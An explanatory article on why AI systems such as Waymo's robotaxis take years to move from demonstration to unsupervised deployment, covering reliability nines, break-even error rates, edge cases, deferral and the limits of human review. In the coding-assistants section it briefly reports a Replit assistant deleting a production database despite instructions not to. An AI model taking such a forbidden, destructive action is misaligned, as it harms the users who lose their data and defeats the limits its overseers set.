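# Why AI systems that demonstrate well take years to deploy: reliability thresholds and rare cases

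## What does it mean that AI deployment was overpredicted?

Forecasters overpredict the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) when it comes later, or spreads less widely, than they said it would. AI systems often do a task well in demonstrations years before anyone relies on them to do it alone, so forecasters who judge by demonstrations tend to expect deployment too soon. Driverless cars are the best-known case. The most common explanation is reliability. A system that succeeds nine times in ten can look finished but still fail far too often to work unsupervised.

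Self-driving cars were demonstrated and, years later, deployed in Austin, Texas. On 20 October 2015 (the date given in Waymo, 2023), a legally blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through residential streets in a small prototype with nobody at the wheel. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo the following year, had built the car. It got past four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a stroller, and made left turns across oncoming traffic. In Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), a project member who watched from the sidewalk said the car was also ready for stranger things, such as a couple on unicycles or a car coming the wrong way down a narrow street, and expressed confidence that it could handle "even the most challenging situations".

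Public service in Austin began on 4 March 2025, nine years and four months after Mahan's ride, when Uber (2025) announced that its app would start matching riders there with driverless Waymo cars. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 21 million miles in Austin without a human driver, by Waymo's own count. Mahan's demonstration needed only one ride to go well, whereas Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

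Nine years overstates the delay, though. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 (Waymo, 2020), five years after the first ride. It expanded to Austin later, for reasons that may have had little to do with how well the car drove.

### Demonstration, deployment and supervision

A *demonstration* shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, usually under chosen conditions. In Mahan's ride, for example, the project team invited the passenger and picked the occasion, and one good trip was little evidence of how the next ten thousand would go.

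*Deployment* is the regular use of a system on real cases, with consequences, by people who did not build it. An Austin resident who requests an Uber to get to work and is sent a Waymo is using a deployed system.

*Unsupervised use* is use in which no person checks the output before it takes effect. A spam filter that deletes messages unseen is unsupervised. A program that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan for a doctor to confirm is supervised, even if a hospital has run it on every patient for years. A forecast can therefore be right about deployment and wrong about unsupervised use. The economic stakes of the two are very different, since the hospital still pays the doctor. A system can also run unsupervised without being deployed, as in the 2015 demonstration, when nobody sat at the wheel.

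The usual measure of unsupervised driving is *rider-only miles*, the miles a car covers on public roads with no human driver in it. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses a slightly stricter standard, describing a service without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that driverless fleets rely on elaborate centres of remote staff, so the companies had in some sense moved the person out of sight. He admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. Both accounts can be true if remote staff respond to a car's requests for help without driving it. Whether that help counts as supervision depends on whether the car waits for a response before it acts.

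### Average performance and the value of a nine

*Average performance* is the share of cases that a system gets right, with every error counted equally. A program that reads 10,000 scans and gets 9,900 right scores 99%, whether it mistook smudges for shadows or missed tumours in the other 100.

Aggregate safety figures can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a complaint by Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that safety dashboards of aggregate figures can work as public relations and play down rare real-world situations and embarrassing traffic jams. Raw crash counts can also overstate danger, because they treat minor contact the same as serious crashes. According to Waymo, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour in 41%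 of the collisions it had to report to the US government.

Engineers often express high reliability in *nines*. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so 90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The table applies this scale to an imaginary service that handles 10,000 cases a day.

| Accuracy | Nines | Failures a day | Gain in accuracy over the row above | Fewer failures a day than the row above |
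|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 9 points | 900 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 0.9 points | 90 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 0.09 points | 9 |

Equal gains in accuracy turn out to be worth very different amounts. Take one percentage point, which always spares this service 100 failures a day. Between 90% and 91% the failures drop from 1,000 to 900, and a company that employs people to clean up after the system needs nearly as many of them as before. Between 98% and 99% the failures drop from 200 to 100, and half the clean-up work disappears. (This assumes that somebody can tell which cases failed. Often nobody can without checking them all, and then the company saves nothing until the system is good enough that it can stop checking.)

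The bottom of the table has the opposite problem. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point, too little to see on a chart from 0 to 100, but it cuts the service's failures from 100 a day to one. An observer who tracks accuracy in points will think progress has stopped at about the time the improvements start to determine whether the system can run unsupervised.

The number of failures depends on the number of rides as well as the failure rate. At California's 51,000 rides a day, a failure rate of one ride in a thousand would produce 51 failed rides daily, and one in ten thousand would still produce about five. These are hypothetical rates, not estimates of Waymo's actual failure rate, and a failure could be anything from a drop-off on the wrong side of the street to a collision. Reliability figures also need a unit, because 99.99% reliability per mile (four nines) is only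 about 99.9% (three nines) over a ten-mile trip.

### Rare cases and the limits that a system works within

An *edge case* is a rare situation that a system's builders did not prepare it for and that it may handle badly, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a burst water main. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term more narrowly, as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter in a scenario, such as unusually heavy rain. It uses "corner case" for a combination of such values, such as heavy rain with the traffic lights out. The broader sense is more useful for forecasting because it depends on the system as well as on the world. If the 2016 account is right that Google's car was ready for unicycles, they were no longer an edge case for that car, even though they were still rare.

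Edge cases are hard to define and slow to collect. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022), a classification of *corner cases* in road traffic for automated driving, describes them as extremely critical, very rare, and so varied in appearance that they are hard to define fully. It has 31 categories for the movements of road users alone. Connected Automated Driving, a European site on automated-vehicle research, notes that few of these cases turn up in everyday driving, and cites German statistics of one fatal accident per 226 million kilometres. The site's alternative is to invent cases at a desk, but this leaves open whether the invented cases are worth preparing for.

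The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds, and each occurs on average once in 100,000 rides. A single demonstration ride then has about a 99% chance of meeting none of them, and will probably impress the passenger. A service with 51,000 rides a day will meet one on about 510 rides daily. A development team that tests with 100 rides a day will meet about one a day, but it will wait nearly three years on average between two sightings of the same kind, so the cases it has to fix will mostly look unrelated.

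By limiting where a system works, builders can reduce the number of rare cases it meets without solving them. An *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and kinds of case in which a system may operate. For vehicles, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which is the conditions for which the makers specifically designed the system, including geography, weather and time of day. Standardland's *ODD*, an online copy of the same definition, gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. When waitlisted riders could first try Waymo's Austin service in October 2024, its domain was 37 square miles of the city, according to Waymo's *Austin, get ready for your first fully autonomous ride!* (2024).

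Developers can also make a system more reliable by narrowing the domain in which it operates. The University of York's safety guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, says developers should show that a vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, notices when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, the guidance suggests restricting the conditions further. "Has it arrived?" is therefore a poor question to ask a forecaster, because a system can reach unsupervised use in 37 square miles and remain years away from it in the rest of the country.

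### The claim, and how it could fail

The reliability explanation is that AI deployment comes later than forecast because unsupervised use requires far higher reliability than demonstrations have shown, and the errors that remain after a good demonstration are rare, varied and slow to remove. Karpathy calls this slow removal of errors a "march of nines". If this explanation is right, we should see people still checking a system's work long after its average performance looks excellent, and unsupervised use starting where errors do little harm or the operating domain is narrow.

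The delay may have had other causes. A company can hold back a car that drives reliably because each vehicle costs too much, regulators have not allowed it, or too few people want the ride. In the conversation with Patel, Karpathy attributed the small size of the driverless fleets to poor economics, and he expected law, insurance and public attitudes to slow other uses of AI as well. According to Infobae, some of the largest US cities remain reluctant to authorise Waymo, and their officials cite lost driving jobs and disrupted traffic. The concern about jobs is unrelated to reliability, but the concern about traffic may be related if the disruption comes from cars that stop in the road because they cannot handle a situation.

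The causes of slow deployment are hard to separate. Extra sensors and remote staff cost money, but a company pays for them partly because the self-driving car is not reliable enough without them. The stage at which progress slows helps to distinguish the causes. A company that keeps a safety driver in the car probably lacks reliability, or proof of it. One that has removed the driver and still grows slowly probably lacks something else, such as money, permission or customers.

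The claim may also have been pushed too far. Someone impressed by the march of nines can go from "later than forecast" to "not for decades", and can apply a lesson from cars to work where a mistake costs a few cents. Karpathy tied the long gap between demonstration and product to tasks where failure has severe consequences, and exempted casual programming in which a bug hurts nobody. Patel argued that developers of driverless cars had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas today's general models already have much of both. He thought moving them into a new kind of work might therefore resemble opening a car service in a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy questioned how much of this the models already have, though he agreed that purely digital work should change much faster than anything physical.

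Robotaxis now carry enough passengers to weaken the most pessimistic view of deployment. Infobae reports that in September 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten US cities and provided over 500,000 paid rides a week. It also compares Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, the total in five cities to the end of June, with the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. Optimists and pessimists can both find correct support in these figures because they mean different things by deployment. Karpathy's standard is driving at such a scale that people no longer need a licence. The technology is far from meeting that standard, but few people who book a robotaxi would use it to judge whether robotaxis have arrived.

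Four kinds of work test the claim in different ways. Driverless cars can kill strangers when they make errors, and their miles and crashes are unusually well recorded. Errors in medicine can be just as grave, but a clinician usually stands between the software and the patient, and the law and hospital habits may keep the clinician there however accurate the software is. Most customer service errors do little harm, and difficult callers can easily be handed to a person, so if the reliability explanation is right, customer service should have been automated early. AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of steps on a computer, can be copied cheaply, but one wrong step can spoil hours of work, and most forecasts about them are for dates still to come.

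## How reliable must a system be before it can work unsupervised?

A system is ready to work unsupervised when giving it a task costs less, including the cost of its errors, than leaving the task to the people who do it now. The *reliability threshold* is the highest error rate at which unsupervised use is still acceptable, and it varies widely between tasks. An error rate of one in ten may be acceptable for sorting support tickets, but not for driving a bus.

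### The break-even rule

Four numbers give a first estimate of the threshold: what a person costs per case, what the machine costs per case, how often the person errs, and what an error costs. The average cost of a case is the cost of handling it plus the error rate times the cost of an error. The machine has the lower average cost when

machine error rate < human error rate + (human cost − machine cost) ÷ cost of an error

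Suppose a person costs $5 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong, while a machine costs $0.50 a case. If an error costs $50, the person costs an average of $6 a case, $5 for the work and $1 for errors. The machine costs the same if it gets 11% of cases wrong, with $0.50 for the work and $5.50 for errors. If an error costs $10,000, the person costs an average of $205 a case, and the machine breaks even at an error rate of about 2.05%.

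| Cost of one error | Highest acceptable machine error rate |
|---|---|
| $5 | 92% |
| $50 | 11% |
| $500 | 2.9% |
| $10,000 | 2.045% |
| $1,000,000 | 2.00045% |

The machine saves $4.50 of labour on every case, which is a lot compared with a $50 error but almost nothing compared with a $10,000 one. As errors become more expensive, the threshold therefore approaches the *human baseline*, the error rate of the people who now do the task, measured under comparable conditions.

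The top row makes sense if a person can redo a failed case for $5. A machine that costs $0.50 per case is then worth trying first even if it nearly always fails, as long as somebody notices the failures.

Under this rule, a machine can also be too expensive to use at any error rate. If the machine costs $8 a case and an error costs $50, even a perfect machine costs more than the person, who costs $6. An expensive driverless car can be in this position.

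### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses one average cost for all errors, and a rare disaster can dominate that average. If one error in a thousand in the $50 case destroys records worth $1 million, the average error costs about $1,050, and the highest acceptable error rate drops from 11% to 2.4%. Someone who had watched a few hundred errors would probably have seen only $50 ones and set the acceptable error rate far too high.

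*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of reliability measures for AI agents but keeps harm out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average score. An average is even less useful when no payment can undo the harm, as with a death, or when one loss would bankrupt the company.

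Errors can also happen together. A hundred clerks who each get 2% of cases wrong make their mistakes on different cases and days. A program with the same average might make no mistakes for 49 days and then, after a faulty update, get every case wrong on the fiftieth. IEC (2022), the international body for electrical standards, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones such as software faults. Every copy of a program has the same fault, so all the copies can fail on the same kind of case at once.

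The cost of an error may depend on who made it. A company whose system replaces a thousand independent drivers becomes answerable for all of the system's crashes, and the public seems to forgive machines less readily than people. If a machine's error costs twice as much as a person's, because of lawsuits or lost customers, the threshold in the $10,000 case falls from 2.05% to about 1.02%, so the machine must make about half as many mistakes as the person it replaces.

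The people who bear the risk may not get a say in choosing the threshold. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a provision in draft EU rules that let makers of automated vehicles define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles, and wanted authorities to set the acceptable safety level instead. Even a maker that applies the break-even rule honestly will count only its own costs.

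### The human baseline

People are very reliable at some dangerous tasks, which makes the human baseline hard to match. In its release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled in 2025, or one death per 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's early estimate for the first half of 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, was lower still, at 1.02.

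If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one death per 91 million miles is one fatal decision in about nine billion, or nearly ten nines of reliability. MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, has only 10,000 test images, too few to distinguish a system with five nines from one with ten. By this rough estimate, a model can get an almost perfect benchmark score and still be many orders of magnitude less reliable than a human driver.

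The comparison is a useful warning, but it overstates the gap. The figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess, and the same death rate is only about eight nines if the unit is a mile. Most wrong decisions also kill nobody. A driver who drifts out of a lane usually drifts back, or another driver brakes, or the car's structure absorbs the impact. Ten nines therefore describes how rarely a mistake turns into a death on the whole road system, and the same protections apply when a machine is driving. The machine needs to kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same roads, rather than reach ten nines on each decision. That standard is hard to meet, but a company can measure it.

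Even that standard depends on which humans are in the comparison. In 2024, 30% of US traffic deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver, according to *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026) in the trucking magazine Land Line. NHTSA's overall rate that year was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, so deaths that didn't involve a drunk driver come to roughly 0.83 per 100 million miles. A machine could therefore be safer than the average driver and still be worse than a sober one. Whether that is good enough depends on which driver it replaces, since it would be safer than driving home drunk but riskier than a taxi with a careful driver.

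The human baseline is also hard to measure precisely. For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, about 10% above NHTSA's estimate for the same six months. In the $10,000 example, the labour saving makes the acceptable error rate only about 2% higher. When the stakes are high, uncertainty about how often people fail can therefore matter more than the money the machine saves.

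### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators base reliability requirements on the severity of a failure, not on a human baseline. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems into classes by severity and gives each class a maximum acceptable probability. These probabilities are orders of magnitude, averaged per flight hour.

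| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

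As with the break-even rule, worse consequences mean a stricter threshold. But the aviation table does not account for cost, so a manufacturer cannot get a looser limit by making the equipment cheaper. At the limit for catastrophic failures, a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would on average have one such failure in more than 300 years.

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a single type of failure. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of the overall rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

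That makes a rough comparison with driving possible. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 death rate on US roads works out at about one death per three million vehicle hours. Aviation's overall objective is about three times stricter than that, and its limit for a single failure condition about 300 times stricter. (An airliner accident can kill hundreds of people, so the two rates do not measure the same harm.)

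Industrial safety engineers use a similar scale. The standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, which rate how dependably a protective system, such as an emergency shutdown valve, does its job. At the top level, a valve that operates only on demand may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, and a system that works continuously may fail dangerously between once in 100 million and once in a billion hours, according to a table from Engineers Ireland. The UK's Health and Safety Executive will not accept a claim that a continuous system fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours.

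The FAA does not treat these numbers as accident-rate goals, and it will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, it also prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer believes that failure to be. A driving program that controls the steering and brakes with nothing independent to catch its mistakes would have trouble meeting that requirement, however well it performs on average.

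The FAA also accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, because testers cannot identify every state it might enter. It lets manufacturers rely instead on a disciplined development process, in which they write down what the system must do, check that the requirements are complete and verify that the design meets them. This process is hard to apply to a model that learns to drive from examples, because nobody wrote down a full list of requirements for it to meet.

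### Using a system that makes too many errors

A company whose system misses the threshold can sometimes narrow the system's operating domain. This removes some rare cases and can make errors less harmful, because a collision at 15 miles an hour usually does less damage than one at 50. But people also make fewer errors in fine weather on slow streets, so the human baseline should come from the same domain, not from a national average that includes harder roads.

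*Deferral* means that a system hands a doubtful case to a person instead of deciding it. A robotaxi defers when it stops and asks remote staff what to do. Unlike the operating domain, which rules out whole kinds of cases in advance, deferral depends on the system's judgment of each case.

Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, an accuracy of 95%. If an error costs $10,000, the system is far from ready to work unsupervised. But suppose it passes the 100 cases it is least confident about to people, and those include 40 of its 50 errors. It then gets 10 of the remaining 900 cases wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. People, at their usual 2% error rate, get two of their 100 cases wrong. The total is 12 errors, compared with 20 if people had handled all 1,000 cases.

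| Who handles the 1,000 cases | Errors | Cost of the work | Total cost at $10,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 | $5,000 | $205,000 |
| The system alone | 50 | $500 | $500,500 |
| The system, deferring 100 cases to people | 12 | $1,000 | $121,000 |

Although the system is worse than the people it works with, the two together do better than either alone. This is probably the most important reason a company can use a system well before its overall accuracy reaches human level.

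This example may overstate the gain in safety, because the cases that confuse a machine may confuse people too. If people get 10% of the deferred cases wrong instead of 2%, the total rises to 20 errors, the same number people would have made on their own. The company would still save $4,000 in labour, but it would not reduce errors.

Deferral also depends heavily on how well the system's confidence scores identify errors. In the example, 80% of the errors had to fall among the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence. If the scores were random, deferring 100 cases would remove only about five errors, and the system would still be 95% accurate on the rest.

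Rabanser and colleagues separate two properties of a system's confidence scores. The scores are *calibrated* if they match the actual success rate, so the system is right on about 80% of the cases it rates at 80%. They *discriminate* if successes get higher scores than failures. A system that reports 95% confidence on every case and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to decide which cases to defer.

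Calibration, the match between the risk of error a system reports and the real risk, matters in deciding which cases to hand to a person. Once the machine has produced an answer, its $0.50 cost is already spent, so deferring the case costs another $5 plus the 2% risk of a human error. The company should keep the machine's answer only if the chance that it is wrong is below 2% plus $5 divided by the cost of an error. That threshold is 12% for a $50 error and about 2.05% for a $10,000 one. If an error costs $10,000, a system that reports a 1% risk when the real risk is 5% will keep cases it should hand over. This is most likely in rare cases, because nothing in a system's past guarantees that it will report low confidence in a situation it has never met. Rabanser and colleagues count predictability, which includes the ability to recognise likely failures, among the most urgent research problems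 for AI agents.

Low-cost retries help when checking the results is also inexpensive. If a system succeeds 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts will produce at least one success in 97.3% of cases, for at most $1.50. But attempts by the same system are rarely independent. A program that misreads an instruction the first time may misread it every time, and if all its failures repeat this way, 30% of cases stay unsolved no matter how often it tries. Retries therefore work best for systems whose failures are partly random, although that randomness would be a serious defect if nobody checked the output.

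### The limits of human review

A company can also pay a person to check every output before it takes effect. Whether this saves money depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer who costs $2 a case is added to the system that errs in 5% of cases, where each error costs $10,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the average cost per case falls to $102.50, half of what a person working alone would cost. If the reviewer catches 50%, the average is $252.50, more than a person working alone would cost. The reviewer has to catch about 60% of the errors for the company to break even.

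Catching errors gets harder as errors become rarer. Someone who checks 200 cases a day will see ten errors a day from a system that is 95% accurate, but only about one a week from one that is 99.9% accurate. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of monitoring in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

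Supervisors can also stop paying attention on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted the company for doing too little to counter complacency among its operators. One crash is weak evidence of how often supervisors stop paying attention, though it fits what Mackworth found.

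Improving a system can make its supervision worse for a while. At 90% accuracy, a reviewer stays alert because there are many errors to correct. At 99.9%, the reviewer has little to do and may approve cases without reading them, even though one error in a thousand can still be far too many for dangerous work. Designers therefore cannot assume that a reviewer will catch the remaining errors.

In aviation, if a manufacturer's safety case depends on the crew recognising a failure and responding to it, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that part of the case too. The FAA's 2024 guidance, as Congress instructed, also emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

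### Coding assistants

People will use AI systems for some tasks before the systems are highly reliable. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants in large numbers while the assistants still made frequent mistakes. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professional developers used them daily. Yet 46% of respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy, while 33% trusted it.

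An unreliable assistant can still be worth using if its errors do little harm and are easy to check. A programmer can run and test the code, then use version control to undo it if it fails. Suppose a piece of work takes a programmer $50 worth of time, an assistant costs $0.50 to try, and checking its attempt takes $10 worth of time. If the attempt fails, the programmer does the work by hand. The assistant then breaks even if it fails 79% of the time. If checking takes $40 worth of time, it breaks even at a failure rate of only 19%.

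In this kind of work, how reliable a tool has to be depends largely on how much effort it takes to check its output. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verifying results, was the most frequent concern about AI. An assistant that writes code faster than anyone can review it may shift the work from writing to checking without saving much effort overall.

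Almost all of this use was supervised, so the spread of coding assistants does not contradict the reliability explanation. But a forecaster who expected adoption only after the assistants became highly reliable would have predicted it too late.

The same AI assistant can make mistakes that are easy to fix, such as writing a function that fails its tests, and mistakes that do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an assistant from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A company can let the assistant work freely on a copy of the database and require a person to approve any change to the real one. The reviewer then has few enough decisions to read each one properly.

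## Why do the last few percent take so long?

A company that wants to stop paying reviewers has to remove the errors they catch. How long that takes depends on how often the system fails and in how many different ways.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose two driving systems each fail once in 1,000 miles. System A has ten types of failure, and each occurs once in 10,000 miles. System B has 10,000 types, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A passenger could not tell them apart, nor could a regulator who looked only at the failure rate.

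Each company now drives 100,000 test miles, sees about 100 failures, and fixes every type it sees. Company A sees the same ten types about ten times each, and once it has fixed them it has no failures left. Company B's failures are nearly all different, so it fixes about 100 types, or 1% of the total, and its car is barely better than before.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of failure | 10 | 10,000 |
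| Miles between failures at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types seen in 100,000 miles | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
| Miles between failures after repairs | No failures left, almost certainly | About 1,010 |
| Miles needed to find and remove 90% of failures | About 23,000 | About 23 million |

The last row gives the miles needed to gain one nine of reliability. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year would cover System A's 23,000 miles in just over a week, but would need 23 years to cover System B's.

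Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, has made this argument with larger numbers. He imagines a company testing a car for a billion miles, with a dangerous surprise every million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company sees each about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, it sees only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

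Koopman calls a long tail like the second car's a *heavy tail*. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. He concluded that a car must also detect when it does not understand a situation, and stay safe anyway. Many unknown dangers would then cause only delays, although a car that stops in a live lane creates a new danger.

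Koopman's argument is conditional. It shows what follows if the tail is heavy, and leaves open how heavy the tail of real driving is.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A team can estimate how much it has still to discover without knowing how many types of failure exist. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. For driving, the *Good-Turing estimate* is

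chance that the next mile brings an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ miles driven

The team can estimate how many new types will appear per mile by dividing the number of types it has seen exactly once by the miles driven. If a type occurs at rate *r* per mile, the chance that it stays hidden for *m* miles and then appears in the next one is about *r* × e^(−*rm*). The chance that it appears exactly once in *m* miles is *rm* × e^(−*rm*), which is *m* times as large. This ratio is the same for every type, however rare, so it also holds when the chances are added up over all types.

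After 100,000 miles, Company B has seen about 99 types exactly once. Its estimate is therefore 99 in 100,000, or one new type every 1,010 miles, which matches the table. Company A has no types it has seen only once, so its estimate is zero, which means only that the rate is too low to measure with this many miles.

The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on how engineers sort failures into types. If a car gets stuck behind a parked mail van one day and a parked fire engine the next, an engineer can record one type or two. The share of types that have occurred only once can range from almost all to almost none, depending on how finely the engineer divides them. A sensible rule is to count two failures as one type if the same repair fixes both, but the team learns that only after the repair. The estimate also assumes that the next mile resembles the earlier ones, and it counts a harmless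 pause the same as a fatal crash.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Even after a rare case is found, a system that learns from examples still has to learn how to handle it. Dangerous events are so rare in driving data that the system gets very little information about them, however much data it has. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*.

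A company with 200 million miles of recordings would have about 20 examples of an event that occurs once in 10 million miles. If it trains its model on random batches of 10,000 miles, only one batch in 1,000 contains the event, and the other 999 contain only ordinary driving. The event can also vary in speed, light, weather and the positions of everyone nearby, so 20 examples cover only a few of its forms.

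Liu and Feng proposed three solutions: training on more of the rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and making the dangerous events less common. Most current attempts to speed up the work rely on the first two.

### The march of nines

People who have built driverless cars describe the same slowness. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said, "Every single nine is a constant amount of work." He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and the second, third, fourth and fifth each take as much work again. He guessed that his team had gone through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, but said he didn't know the number.

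Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, thinks the work grows as a system becomes more reliable. On the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in 2026, he said driverless cars are "deceptively easy to get started" on and cited an engineers' rule of thumb that "every next nine takes 10x more".

Dolgov also said a working demonstration is "at best 1% of the work", according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of a talk he gave for the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The summary is unreliable, because it also describes Google's early demonstrations as the "first 90% of the work", which contradicts the 1% figure. Perhaps Dolgov meant the first nine of reliability, a system that works 90% of the time.

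These rules of thumb give very different estimates. If a demonstration is the first nine and a finished product needs six, the demonstration is a sixth of the work by Karpathy's rule and about one part in 100,000 by the tenfold rule. For the demonstration to be 1% of the work, each nine would have to take a little over twice as much work as the one before.

The cost of the next nine depends heavily on which rule is right. Kevin Kelly's essay *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, puts Waymo's spending so far at about $25 billion, without giving a source. If that bought five nines, a sixth would cost $5 billion under Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal work, and about $225 billion if each nine costs ten times as much as the last. Kelly calls the equal-work rule "workplace folklore", which seems fair.

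Both rules could still be right, for different systems. In System B, where every type is equally rare, each further nine takes the same 23 million miles. Now imagine a system with ten types of failure that occur once in 10,000 miles, ten that occur once in 100,000, ten that occur once in a million, and so on. Removing each group cuts the failure rate about tenfold, but finding the next group takes ten times as many miles. With a heavier tail, where each rarer group has ten times as many types as the last, every group causes as many failures as the others, and removing the commonest hardly helps. (Miles are only a stand-in for work here. An engineer may need a day to fix one failure and a year to fix another.)

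Karpathy and Dolgov both saw the work from inside, so their testimony is good evidence that most of it comes after the demonstration, but poor evidence for any particular ratio. To test the ratios, a company would have to measure its failure rate the same way for years on the same kinds of road, and record the engineering hours and computing spent on each additional nine of reliability. A count of each type of failure would show how heavy the tail is. California for years published how often test drivers took over from the software, but each company decided which takeovers to count, and the companies tested on different roads.

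The little data that exists loosely fits the rules. *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* (Buteau, 2026), a digest of Dolgov's talks and Waymo's posts, reports that within 18 months Google's team met its first goals of driving 100,000 autonomous miles and completing ten set routes of 100 miles without a human taking over. The project began in 2009, so this was about 9% of its 17 years to date. The share of the effort was probably smaller, because the team grew.

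Each additional nine of reliability doesn't always take the same amount of work. When Waymo's engineers began using deep neural networks to detect pedestrians, with help from the research group Google Brain, they cut the error rate a hundredfold in a few months, a gain of two nines. That result covers only one component of the car, and a car that detects pedestrians perfectly can still misjudge what they will do. But it shows that a new method can remove errors much faster than more work with the old one.

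### Repairs that cause new failures

Some of the work goes into fixing problems that earlier fixes caused. A learned model uses the same internal settings in every situation, so a change that improves its behavior in one situation can worsen it in another. A car that learns to brake sooner for anything that might be a child will also brake more often for plastic bags, and the driver behind may hit the car.

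Suppose each repair has a 50% chance of creating a new type of failure as rare as the one it removed. The team then needs two repairs, on average, to reduce the number of failure types by one. If the chance is 90%, it needs ten. The new failures are also hard to notice. If one occurs once in 10 million miles, a test drive of 100,000 miles has a 99% chance of missing it, so engineers have to replay large collections of old cases after every change.

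New technology can be hard to adopt even when it is better. Waymo has rebuilt its driving software around three successive kinds of neural network. According to Summify, Dolgov thinks the hard part was bringing each one into a working, safety-critical service without making anything worse.

### A world that keeps changing

New failures also appear as roads change. Cities redesign junctions, manufacturers sell new kinds of scooter, and crews set up construction zones, which Waymo's cars have mishandled. People change their behaviour in response to the cars too. Karpathy mentioned people putting traffic cones on Waymos, and expected other kinds of AI to face similar interference.

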